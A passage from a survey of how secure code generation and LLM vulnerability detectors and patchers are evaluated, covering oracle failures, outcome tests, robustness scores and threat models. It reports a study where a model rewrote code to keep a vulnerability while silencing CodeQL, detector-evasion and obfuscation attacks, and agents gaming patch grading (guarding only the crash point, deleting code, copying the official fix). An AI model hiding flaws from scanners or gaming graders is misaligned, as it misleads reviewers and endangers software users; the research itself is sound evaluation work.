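Peng and colleagues also give an example of what they consider a false alarm from CodeQL. The function takes the last two parts of the host name and checks whether they end in "example.com". They call this function secure, but the last two parts of "attack-example.com" are the whole name, which ends in "example.com". The function would accept the attacker's site, so the human reviewers were wrong to treat CodeQL's warning as a false alarm.

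*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) checked generated code with three static analysers and two language models, and found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities, including one in a program that ran a user's shell script without checking it. Other analysers miss different vulnerabilities. *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that loads a visitor's data with Python's `pickle` module, which lets an attacker run arbitrary code. CodeQL missed this vulnerability, but Bandit and GPT-4o flagged it.

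Static analysers also work poorly on code fragments. CyberSecEval, an older benchmark, contains 1,916 samples that a static analyser had flagged as vulnerable in their original projects. When Peng and colleagues ran the same analyser on the samples alone, it flagged only 562 of them, because many had syntax errors or missing dependencies.

### Silencing CodeQL without fixing the flaw

*Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) measured how easily CodeQL can stop detecting a flaw it has already found. The study used 172 source-to-sink flows that CodeQL had detected among confirmed vulnerabilities in real JavaScript packages. Most involved path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, or command injection.

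Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the warning for each flow and asked it to rewrite one function so that the flaw remained, the warning disappeared and the change looked like ordinary maintenance. The model had no information about CodeQL's internal rules, and it had three independent attempts per flow. One author then checked all 514 valid rewrites, and a second checked every apparent success and a tenth of the rest.

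At least one rewrite silenced the warning for 26.2% of the flows, at about $0.51 per silenced flow. A single attempt would have silenced 13.6%. In 63 of the 70 successful rewrites, CodeQL no longer reported any flaw of that kind in the function.

For comparison, the same model refactored the same functions without seeing the warnings. None of its 516 rewrites silenced CodeQL, even though they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with 3 for the rewrites that did silence it. Blind refactoring could still silence CodeQL on as many as about 2% of flows, and possibly more if the edits were more varied, since the model's three attempts at a function usually produced the same refactoring.

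Adding more analysers helped only partly. Cao and colleagues tried the successful rewrites on two other tools. Of the 30 rewrites of flaws that both tools found in the original code, 16 escaped all three analysers. These were mostly path traversal flaws. The experiment covered only JavaScript. The team traced the data by hand to confirm that it still reached the dangerous operation, but did not build working exploits.

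An apparent security gain may therefore mean only that the oracle failed to detect a flaw. GitHub counts a fix from its Copilot Autofix tool as successful if the CodeQL warning disappears, no new warning appears and the project's tests still pass. A rewrite that hides the flaw from CodeQL would meet all three conditions, because ordinary tests don't try to exploit it.

The two conditions also suggest when a static analyser is safe to use in a robustness test. If a model has never had feedback from the analyser, the analyser's gaps probably affect the original and reworded requests about equally, so comparing them is still informative. If the model's training or the software around it has relied on the analyser, a clean scan may only mean that the system has learned to avoid warnings, so the tester needs a different oracle.

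### Testing what the program does

CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, runs each program and checks the outcome, however the model wrote the code, instead of using static analysers. Its 119 tasks span five languages and 31 classes of flaw. Each task comes with functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions. The secure solution must pass every test, while the insecure one must pass the functional tests but fail a security test. This confirms that working code for the task can be insecure and that the tests detect it when it is.

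In the redirect task, the model has to write a function that returns the address a visitor supplies if it belongs to the given domain, and otherwise returns the site's own address. A functional test passes in `https://music.example.com/player` and checks that the function returns the same address. A security test passes in `https://attack-example.com` and checks that it returns `https://example.com`. Other tasks need different checks, such as a time limit for code that an attacker could make run forever, or a sanitizer for memory errors in C. The prompts avoid words like "safe", which would cue the model to consider security.

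CWEval's main score, func-sec@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k programs both works and is secure. If the model has written n programs for a task and c of them pass every test, then

```
func-sec@k = average over tasks of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. In the ten-program example, c is 3, so the score is 30% for k = 1 and about 92% for k = 5. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can recognise the good program among the five. Developers can often do that for function by running the code, but much less easily for security, so k = 1 is closer to what they experience.

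GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, wrote working code 80.8% of the time in a single attempt (k = 1), and code that was both working and secure 50.2% of the time. Adding one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of working and secure code from 43.2% to 47.1%, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 39.6% to 36.9%.

Outcome tests still miss attacks that nobody has thought of. They also take a lot of work, which Peng and colleagues give as the reason for having only 119 tasks. To cover more tasks, Dai and colleagues had a language model generate about 7.5 functional tests for each of more than 1,000 tasks, but they still relied on analysers and model judges to assess security.

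### The audit of secure-generation methods

The most direct study of robustness in secure code generation is an audit by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* They tested three methods that are meant to make models write safer code:

- **SVEN** adds learned numbers, called a prefix, to the model's input to steer it towards secure code. The audit used it with CodeGen models of up to 6.1 billion parameters.
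- **SafeCoder** fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure examples, in this case CodeLlama-7B.
- **PromSec** repairs vulnerable code by repeatedly revising the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo until a static analyser finds nothing wrong or the attempts run out.

All three used models far behind current ones, so the rates are a poor guide to what a developer would get today. The scoring problems would also affect tests of newer models.

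GPT-4o wrote the prompt changes. One change reversed security advice, turning a comment like "validate inputs" into "disable input validation". Another replaced the instructions with an informal question from a student. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the team also removed all but one comment, or turned the remaining comment into a short question. For PromSec, they added reassuring comments, comments about insecure practices, example inputs and outputs, or up to 200 lines of dead code.

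Tessa and colleagues first scored each method much as its developers had. On the original prompts, CodeQL rated 93.7% of the programs from SVEN's 2.7-billion-parameter model secure. Reversed advice lowered this by about 13 points and the student's question by about 9. SafeCoder fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with reversed advice and to 86.3% with the student's question. Bandit rated 88% of PromSec's programs secure at the start, and the share rated secure rose under every change, reaching 98% with the 200 lines of dead code. Tessa and colleagues suggest that messier prompts trigger more rounds of repair, but they also suspect that PromSec has learned to pass Bandit's checks.

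They then scored security and function together on CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability. Each task has an insecure solution, a secure one and tests for both function and security. For code completion, the team used 67 of the tasks and expected ten programs for each. The percentages below are shares of all expected programs, so a missing program counts against the method.

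| Original prompts | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit finds no flaw | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o judges the code secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Doesn't run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

CodeQL's figures are 7 to 22 times as high as those from the tests. According to the paper's abstract, 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs don't work, but those are shares of all expected programs. The share among programs that CodeQL passed is probably higher for SVEN and SafeCoder. CodeQL passed 66.3% of SVEN's expected programs and flagged 13.1%. Even if every flagged program was broken, at least 32.9% of the expected programs were broken but passed, which is about half of those CodeQL passed. The same calculation gives at least 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec.

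Broken code can take several forms. In one case, PromSec wrote a working script that generated an encryption key but left out the function the task had asked for. Dai and colleagues found a more extreme example with CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model's choice of each next token. The original model had written a working program with a file-handling flaw, but with CodeGuard+ it produced little more than the imports and the function's first line. That output would pass any security scan.

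### What remains after the prompts change

Tessa and colleagues repeated the joint scoring for two of the changes, the reversed advice and the student's question. They report that only 3% to 17% of programs were then both secure and functional. This range comes from their "consensus score", which is supposed to require a pass from CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests.

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
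|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, original prompts | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Tests, reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Tests, student's question | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Consensus, original prompts | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| Consensus, reversed advice | 9.3% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Consensus, student's question | 3.4% | 4.3% | 15.2% |

The consensus figures can't be right as described. A program that passes all four checks must also pass the tests, so the consensus rate can't exceed the test rate, yet it does in every column. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus rate matches GPT-4o's verdicts almost exactly under all three conditions, which suggests the team left the tests out of the calculation. The consensus rates also don't show the "collapse" the paper describes, because they were already between 7% and 15.5% on the original prompts, and two of them rose with reversed advice.

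The test results are more believable, and they show all three methods doing worse under both changes. SafeCoder got only slightly worse with reversed advice, while PromSec lost about three quarters of its successes. Some of the decline came from missing answers. SafeCoder produced 73.4% of the expected programs on the original prompts but only 45.7% with the student's question. This explains most of the fall in its CodeQL score from 64.8% to 37.3%, because among the programs it produced, the share that passed CodeQL fell only from about 88% to 82%.

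These two changes also alter what the prompt asks for. The reversed advice openly asks for insecure code, and GPT-4o was instructed to make the student's question request behaviour that would lead to the vulnerability. A secure-generation method should arguably resist such requests, but a model that follows them may be doing what the user asked. The change closest to a neutral rewording turned the one remaining comment into a question, and it lowered SVEN's and SafeCoder's CodeQL scores by only 2 to 3 points. Tessa and colleagues didn't report results for that change under joint scoring.

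At least one of the tests is unfair too. The task asks for a function that loads a login token with `cPickle`, a version of Python's `pickle`. The test supplies the token in JSON instead, so a function that follows the request will fail. A good programmer would avoid `cPickle` because it is unsafe here, but would still have to guess the token's format. If many tasks are like this, the test rates are too low.

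The audit also doesn't compare its results with those of the unmodified models on CodeSecEval. CodeGen is weak at programming even without SVEN, so SVEN may not cause most of its broken code. Peng and colleagues did make this comparison for SafeCoder. Fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B with SafeCoder cut its rate of working programs from 30.8% to 15.4%, and its rate of programs that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the working programs, the secure share rose only from about 45% to 48%. Dai and colleagues also found that many such methods cut the original model's joint performance by more than half.

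Two oracles can give similar totals while passing different programs, so GPT-4o's figures as a judge can be close to the test results without the two agreeing on which programs are secure. GPT-4o called about nine in ten of SVEN's programs insecure, and a judge that rejects nearly everything will always give a low security score. GPT-4o may also react to text that the tester has added, because a model judge reads comments, which static analysers ignore. With reversed advice, SafeCoder copied a comment into its answer that described the code as "a serious security risk".

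### Patches that stop the crash

In repair, the tester usually has an input that triggers the flaw, so the simplest oracle is to run that input again on the patched program. Pogorelec (2026) reported in an October Help Net Security article, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, that a patch can pass this check without fixing the bug. The article is based on *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* by Le, Shi and Xing (2026).

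Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs from 84 open source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They checked whether each patched program still built, survived ten runs of the exploit input and passed the project's existing tests. They then added the tests the project's developers had written for their own fix.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
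| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so those were little help in telling good patches from bad ones.

A patch can fix a flaw and still fail a developer's test. Le and colleagues describe a bug in PHP's `range` function, which crashed when a program passed it a number and an array. One possible patch raises an error whenever either value isn't text. This removes the memory error behind the crash, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Developers' tests can also be too narrow, so passing them doesn't prove that a patch is correct.

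In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects, scoring security and function separately. To check security, they used fuzzing to find more inputs that triggered each flaw, usually dozens. This would catch the patch for `read_name` that blocks only −1. To check function, they ran the project's tests and compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with its output under a carefully checked reference patch.

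| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops all known crashes | Keeps the right behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | – | 63.4% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 scores well above Gemini 3.5 Flash on the crash test, but Gemini scores slightly higher on the full set of checks. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check, 41 added a guard near the crash point and left the flaw reachable by other routes. An agent called Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information from encrypted connections.

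These tasks are harder than average because Shen and colleagues chose only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that agents couldn't reproduce a fix from memory. They did some of the rewriting with NatGen. All of NatGen's transformations had failed the check by Hort and colleagues, but Shen's team repaired by hand any that broke the code.

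Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex, and about the same share from an agent called Atlantis, left the underlying flaw partly unfixed. The method also requires a reference patch, which doesn't exist for a newly discovered flaw.

Papers on repair don't always define success the same way. *ExploreRepair* (2026) uses two benchmarks. On the first, a patch that only stops the exploit is "plausible", and it must also pass the project's tests to be "successful". The second has no such tests, so any patch that stops the exploit counts as successful.

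Grading can also reject a correct fix. In one case that Le and colleagues describe, an agent fixed the flaw and improved a test in a file that the developers had also changed. The grading program couldn't combine the two sets of changes, so it recorded a failure. In another case, an agent with web access found the developers' fix online and followed it, which no test of the finished patch could reveal.

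Telling the agent how to build and test the project raised the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. A robustness test that rewords a bug report therefore has to keep information such as build and test instructions the same in every version.

Mierczuk and colleagues used language models to grade patches for their six difficult CVEs, with the developers' own fixes as a baseline. Claude and ChatGPT differed systematically in how they graded their own work, so both models graded each patch and the team averaged the two grades. People reviewed the disagreements. The team also checked each agent's transcript for attempts to look up the official fix, and left patches from those runs out of the main scores.

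## Ordinary variation, deliberate attack and the scores for each

Once an oracle has judged every answer, the tester turns the verdicts into a score, and the right score depends on who is changing the code. Programmers rename variables and move code into helper functions without trying to fool the detector, so the useful score for their edits is how often the detector is still right on average. An attacker can try several versions of the flawed code and submit whichever one gets past the detector, so the useful score for attacks is the share of flaws that the detector catches in every version. Papers call both scores "robustness", although they can differ widely.

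Suppose developers make only two kinds of edit. Renaming accounts for 90% of their edits and flips 2% of a detector's correct answers. Moving code into a helper function accounts for the other 10% and flips 30%. On average, an edit then flips 4.8% of the correct answers. A paper that weighted the two kinds equally would report 16%, and an attacker who could choose between them would succeed on 30% to 32% of the flaws.

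A tester has to know how often developers make each change to get the first number right. Few catalogues of changes record this. Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers usually craft the changes by hand, without regard to the surrounding program. Even with a list taken from real project histories, a tester can't compute a meaningful average without knowing how frequent each change is.

### Who is trying to fool the model

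People who misspell words in restaurant reviews are rarely trying to fool a sentiment model, but a spammer can reword a message until it gets past the filter. A malicious contributor to a software project can likewise rewrite code until it gets past a security scanner, and only has to succeed once. The contributor may even be able to test the code in private first, using the scanner or a similar open model. Some other language tasks, such as forum moderation, also have opponents, but most of the tasks in the NLP suites don't. For a team that scans only its own code, where most flaws are honest mistakes, the average is still the more useful score.

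Attackers may also want a detector to flag harmless code as vulnerable. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that make a detector raise so many false alarms that the people checking them can't keep up. A test that uses only vulnerable functions would miss these attacks.

A threat model states who changes the input, what they want, what they know and what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against deliberate attacks, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For example, no detector can withstand every possible change to `read_name`, since an attacker with no restrictions could hide the whole function in an encrypted file.

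*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts the computing effort an attack needs as part of the attacker's capability. Its scale of attacker knowledge runs from "white-box", with full access to the model and its defences, to "no-box", with no direct access at all. Robustness researchers mostly assume white-box access, because it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. But few people who want to get a flaw past a commercial scanner have that access. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that research often treats knowledge and capabilities as all or nothing, whereas a real attacker might be limited to, say, scanning ten files a day.

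Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, give a fairly complete threat model. In it, an automated scanner has flagged some code, and the attacker wants the code to pass with the flaw still in place. The threat model covers attackers who can see inside the language model, attackers who can only send it code, and attackers who have the language model but lack the computing power for a full attack. It excludes human reviewers and systems that combine a language model with other analysers, so the results don't apply to a project where somebody also reads the code.

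For `read_name`, the attacker would try to get a verdict of "not vulnerable" while a length of −1 still reaches `memcpy`. The threat model would also have to state whether the attacker may edit only this function or the whole file, whether the attacker sees each verdict, and how many attempts are allowed, since a detector that withstands one attempt may fail against twenty.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering attacks on AI systems in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. If attackers who can see inside detector A succeed 40% of the time, and attackers who can only submit code to detector B succeed 20%, B isn't necessarily safer. The same caution applies to prompts. The reversed security advice that Tessa and colleagues tested would come from somebody who wants insecure code or is badly misinformed, so averaging its effect with that of typos makes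 little sense.

### Four scores from one experiment

Suppose a detector finds the flaws in 100 of 200 vulnerable functions. After a perturbation, it misses 15 of those 100 but finds 10 that it missed before. Researchers could describe this result with any of four scores:

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | changed answers / all answers | 25 / 200 = 12.5% |
| Relative drop | (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / clean accuracy | (50% − 47.5%) / 50% = 5% |
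| Conditional success rate | correct detections that flip / correct detections on the original code | 15 / 100 = 15% |
| Recall drop | correct detections that flip / all vulnerable functions | 15 / 200 = 7.5 points |

The last two, as Sun and colleagues define them, do not count the 10 new detections. Leaving these out makes sense for an attack, because nobody trying to hide a flaw would submit a change that exposes it, but it makes less sense for ordinary edits, which produce new detections as well as lost ones.

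The flip rate counts changes in both directions, but it can make a bad detector look good, such as one that always answers "vulnerable". *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which cipher encrypted a file, includes a crude rule that looks only at the file's size. The rule's answers never changed when testers altered the contents without changing the size. A more accurate classifier that looked at the contents changed 76.1% of its answers when testers added 16 zero bytes to the front of the file. The paper calls the crude rule "robustly wrong". A flip rate should therefore be reported with the clean score, which is the score on unaltered inputs.

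Relative drop has a similar problem. If one detector falls from 90% to 72% and another from 50% to 45%, the first has a relative drop of 20% and the second 10%. The second looks more robust, but the first is still right far more often after the change. The score is also unstable when the clean accuracy is low. A gain of 10 points is a relative gain of 50% for a model that started at 20%, but 12.5% for one that started at 80%.

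Testers also have to decide how to score refusals and garbled answers. Sun and colleagues count both as resistance, since they consider an attack successful only if the detector clearly answers "benign". This avoids overstating the attack's success, but in practice it is the right choice only if the build process blocks code whenever the detector fails to give a clear answer.

### Gains that cancel losses

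*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* gives the clearest evidence of how much overall accuracy can hide. GPT-4o rewrote 565 vulnerable files in 12 ways, from deleting comments to restructuring the control flow, and 15 language models examined every version. A detection counted only if the model reported the right type of flaw. The loss and gain columns show shares of all comparisons, averaged over models and rewrites. The last column shows losses divided by the detection rate on the original files.

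| Language | Detected before | Lost | Gained | Net change | Share of original detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% | −2.6 points | 18% |
| C++ | 19.1% | 9.2% | 6.4% | −2.8 points | 48% |
| C | 14.6% | 8.4% | 7.1% | −1.3 points | 58% |
| Python | 17.1% | 7.5% | 6.7% | −0.8 points | 44% |

On the C++ files, the average model found about 19 flaws in 100 before a rewrite and 16 after it. It lost about 9 of its original 19 detections, nearly half, and found 6 flaws that it had missed before. The totals understate the damage because the new detections offset most of the lost ones.

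Some changes improved detection. When GPT-4o deleted the comments from the Solidity files, which contain blockchain programs, DeepSeek-V3's detection rate rose from 83% to 88%. The study's explanation is that rewriting can remove misleading cues. This is plausible for comments, which often describe what the programmer meant the code to do.

The scoring allows another explanation. A model got credit if the right type of flaw appeared anywhere in its list, and every file in the test had a flaw, so the scoring did not penalize longer lists. A model that reported more flaws in odd-looking code could therefore gain detections without understanding the code any better. Some evidence suggests this happened. When the study counted any report of a flaw as a success, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after GPT-4o replaced meaningful names with meaningless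 ones. When the model had to name the right type, the rate rose only from 8% to 17%.

Some of the missed detections may not be errors. The most damaging rewrite made the program run through a small custom interpreter, and this attack succeeded about 80% of the time on the C and C++ files. It is also one of the hardest rewrites to do correctly. If GPT-4o accidentally removed a flaw while rewriting the code, the detector was right to stop reporting it.

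The same change can have opposite effects on different datasets. In tests of ten detectors from four families of neural network, inserting dead code improved performance on Devign and lowered it on BigVul. Averaging the two results would make dead code look fairly harmless. Renaming hurt the detectors that use a program's words and had little effect on those that use only its structure, which can't be misled by names but also can't learn from them.

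### Averages and rankings

Wu and colleagues' comparison of seven detectors, which found little link between clean scores and robustness, also shows how averaging can affect a ranking. They applied their six attacks to C and C++ functions from BigVul, half of which were vulnerable. Some attacks apply only to vulnerable functions or only to safe ones, so they measured changes in accuracy instead of F1. The table gives the mean relative change in accuracy for six of the detectors under the four attacks they used on both languages.

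| Detector | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −2.5% | −6.9% |
| GPT-4o | −6.3% | +6.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | −17.3% | −10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −17.4% | −19.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −21.7% | −20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −29.1% | −31.5% |

GPT-4o's two figures nearly cancel, averaging +0.2%, while UniXcoder's average −4.7%. If the sign is ignored, GPT-4o changed by an average of 6.5% and UniXcoder by 4.7%, which puts UniXcoder first. Wu and colleagues rank GPT-4o first overall, but the order of the top two depends on whether gains are allowed to offset losses. The gap between these two and the other four is much larger under either method.

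The paper calls the changes attacks, but its ranking is based on averages across all of them. Three of the six attacks, which used misleading names or fake safety checks, fooled all seven detectors to some degree. Two of the others generally failed. An attacker would choose the ones that work, so the average understates the risk an attacker poses.

### Surviving every change

For an attacker who can choose from a catalogue, Sun and colleagues introduced complete resistance:

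```
complete resistance = correct detections that survive every perturbation
                      / correct detections on the original code
```

Suppose a detector starts with 100 correct detections, and each of five perturbations flips 15 of them. Each perturbation leaves 85% of the detections in place, so the average is 85%. Complete resistance depends on which detections flip:

| Detections that flip | Average kept | Complete resistance |
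|---|---|---|
| The same 15 every time | 85% | 85% |
| 15 at random each time | 85% | about 44% |
| A different 15 every time | 85% | 25% |

Suppose five perturbations each get 15 of 100 flaws past a model. If all five work on the same 15 flaws, an attacker gains nothing from having five instead of one, and the model catches the other 85 in every version. If the perturbations succeed independently, the model catches about 44 flaws in every version (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). If each perturbation works on a different 15 flaws, 75 flaws have at least one version that gets through. When a paper reports only the five separate success rates, readers cannot tell which case applies.

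If each of m perturbations flips a share f of the correct detections, complete resistance must be between 1 − mf (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − f. Adding perturbations widens this range. With ten perturbations that each flip 15%, complete resistance could be anything from 0% to 85%.

Sun and colleagues tested six detectors and found that, for five of them, at most 13% of correct detections remained correct under every change in the catalogue.

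Adding a perturbation can only lower complete resistance or leave it unchanged. If a sixth perturbation flipped another 15 detections in the last row of the table, complete resistance would drop from 25% to 10%, even though the detector hadn't changed. The average could rise or fall, and adding a dozen harmless changes such as blank lines would raise it. So a researcher can make a detector look worse by adding perturbations and reporting complete resistance, or better by adding harmless ones and reporting the average. Two complete-resistance scores are comparable only if both tests used the same catalogue of perturbations and allowed the same number of attempts.

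For the same reason, a single faulty perturbation, like those that Hort and colleagues rejected, lowers the worst-case score more than the average. Suppose one of five perturbations accidentally removes the flaw in 10% of the functions. A perfect detector would correctly change its answer for those functions, but the test would wrongly count those changes as errors. The detector's average would be 98%, and its complete resistance would be 90%.

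### Flips that happen without any change

Language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose each of the 100 correct detections has a 5% chance of flipping on a rerun, independently each time. After five reruns of the identical code, the expected share that survives is

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.774
```

or about 77%. A tester who ran five perturbations that had no effect whatsoever would therefore measure a complete resistance of 77%, and might report that attackers could hide 23% of the flaws.

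The 5% average isn't enough to predict this figure, because the randomness may be concentrated in a few cases. If 90 of 100 detections never change and the other 10 are missed half the time, the average chance of a flip is still 5%, but about 90% of the detections survive five reruns. The tester therefore has to run the model on the original code as many times as there are perturbations and compare the two survival rates. If 77% of detections survive the reruns and 60% survive the perturbations, the changes to the code account for only 17 of the 40 points lost.

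Several recent studies have measured how much models' findings vary between runs when the input is unchanged. Snyk, a company that sells a static analyser, ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 158 flaws found by both the models and Snyk's analyser, 134 (84.8%) appeared in all five runs. The share ranged from 74.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 at medium. Of the 161 findings that did not match the analyser's, only 22 appeared in all five runs. Both Opus models now have stronger successors.

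The 84.8% isn't quite comparable with complete resistance, which is measured only on what the model got right in one particular run. The 158 flaws include some that a model missed in its first run. Calculated the same way as complete resistance, the expected share of flaws that also appeared in the other four runs would be between about 87% and 97%.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of Pillow, an image library for Python. An AI agent judged 8,115 candidate locations and gave 93.1% of them the same verdict in all ten runs, largely because most candidates never looked like flaws in any run. The scans reported an average of about 134 findings each and 243 different findings in total. Only 56 findings appeared in every scan, about 42% of the average scan's total. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results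 over three identical runs, though Gemini came close.

Results can also be very stable across reruns. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times on 150 tasks that required calling the right software function with the right arguments. The models ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes their output least random. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks changed between success and failure. The team also tried four harmless rewordings of each request, such as removing extra spaces. Each model's accuracy stayed within about two points, but the set of tasks it got right changed more.

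Chen and colleagues say that rewording affects results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning does. This overstates the difference, because they measured rewording by the spread of results on individual tasks and rerunning by the spread of total scores. Their figures imply that two rewordings typically gave different results on 1% to 3.5% of the tasks, compared with 0.1% to 1.2% for two reruns. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both figures were about 1%, so rewording may have had no effect beyond the variation between reruns. The reruns may have agreed so well because these tasks are far shorter than a security scan.

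Whether a detector should be penalized for changing its verdict when rerun on the same code depends on the threat model. When measuring the effect of a code change, these flips are noise to subtract. But if an attacker can resubmit unchanged code without limit, and the scanner misses the flaw 5% of the time, the chance of at least one miss passes 50% on the fourteenth attempt. A project could prevent this by keeping a record of code that earlier scans flagged.

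### ReCode's worst case without an attacker

Generated code needs slightly different scores, because the model writes a new program for each version of the prompt. In ReCode, Wang and colleagues create s random versions of each prompt with a given perturbation and take the worst result. When the model writes one program per version, the scores are:

```
robust pass     = problems solved in all s versions / all problems
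robust drop     = (clean pass rate − robust pass) / clean pass rate
robust relative = (problems lost + problems gained) / all problems
```

A problem counts as lost if the model solved the original but failed at least one altered version, and as gained if it failed the original but solved at least one altered version. Robust relative therefore covers every problem where the result changed in either direction.

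Robust pass uses the same formula as CWEval's func-sec@k when the model makes n attempts at every version and the user may try k of them. The number of programs that both work and are secure becomes the number of attempts in which the model solved all s versions.

The three scores can rank models differently. These are the results on HumanEval for all the changes to the task description together:

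| Model | Clean pass rate | Robust pass | Robust drop | Robust relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5% | 12.8% | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

A lower robust relative score is meant to be better. GPT-J's is by far the lower of the two, mainly because it failed most problems however the tester worded the prompt, so few of its results changed. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores for this reason. Both models are from 2022 or earlier, so the numbers are useful only for illustrating the scores.

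CodeGen solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 original problems but only about 21 in every version, so it lost about 29. Its robust relative score corresponds to 58 problems. Subtracting those losses leaves about 29 problems that it failed at first but solved in at least one altered version. Neither robust pass nor robust drop reflects those gains.

Robust pass is a worst-case score, but it doesn't involve an attacker. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use feedback from the model because they take a lot of computation and often produce unnatural prompts. The score doesn't measure ordinary performance either, since a model fails a problem if it fails any one of 50 versions (ten perturbations with five versions each). CodeGen's robust drop is 58% whether its 29 lost problems each failed in one version or in all 50. On a typical version, the model would lose only about 1% of the problems it could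 solve in the first case, and 58% in the second.

The drop also grows with s, just as complete resistance falls with a longer catalogue. In tests with one to ten versions, it grew most for the perturbations with the most random variation. Wang and colleagues recommend five versions as a compromise between thoroughness and the computation required, which rises in proportion to s.

### What combined changes add

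All of these scores can miss failures that occur only when two changes are combined. A detector might still classify `read_name` correctly when `n` has a meaningless name, because the check and the copy are side by side. It might also classify it correctly when the copy is in a helper function, because the names show what the code does. With both changes, it would have neither clue and might fail. Real edits often combine such changes, since a programmer who moves code into a helper usually renames a few things too.

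The number of combinations grows quickly. Five perturbations that can each be on or off give 31 combinations, and more if the order matters. Complete resistance measured on single changes is therefore an upper limit on what a detector would achieve against an attacker who can combine them.

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) looks for combinations of prompt changes that cause many failures while leaving the text close to the original. Its experiments on code apply typos, random capitals, stray spaces and blank lines to HumanEval and MBPP prompts. Each type of change has six levels, from none to severe, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Closeness to the original matters because the most severe combinations, though they cause many failures, produce prompts that no user would write.

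TESTNAV keeps a combination if no other is at least as good at both lowering accuracy and preserving the text, and better at one of them. Such a combination is called Pareto-optimal. If combination A lowers accuracy by 10 points and B lowers it by 8 while altering the text more, TESTNAV drops B. If B altered the text less than A, it would keep both. TESTNAV finds these combinations with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mixes and slightly changes the best ones found so far.

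To check the search, the team also tested all 1,296 combinations. With similarity measured by how many short runs of characters two texts share, 18 of the 20 Pareto-optimal combinations on HumanEval and 23 of the 24 on MBPP involved two or more kinds of change. This is weak evidence for combining changes, because 98% of all combinations involve two or more kinds. Single changes were overrepresented among the Pareto-optimal combinations. Combinations of all four kinds made up 48% of the total, but only 3 of the 20 Pareto-optimal ones on HumanEval and 5 of the 24 on MBPP.

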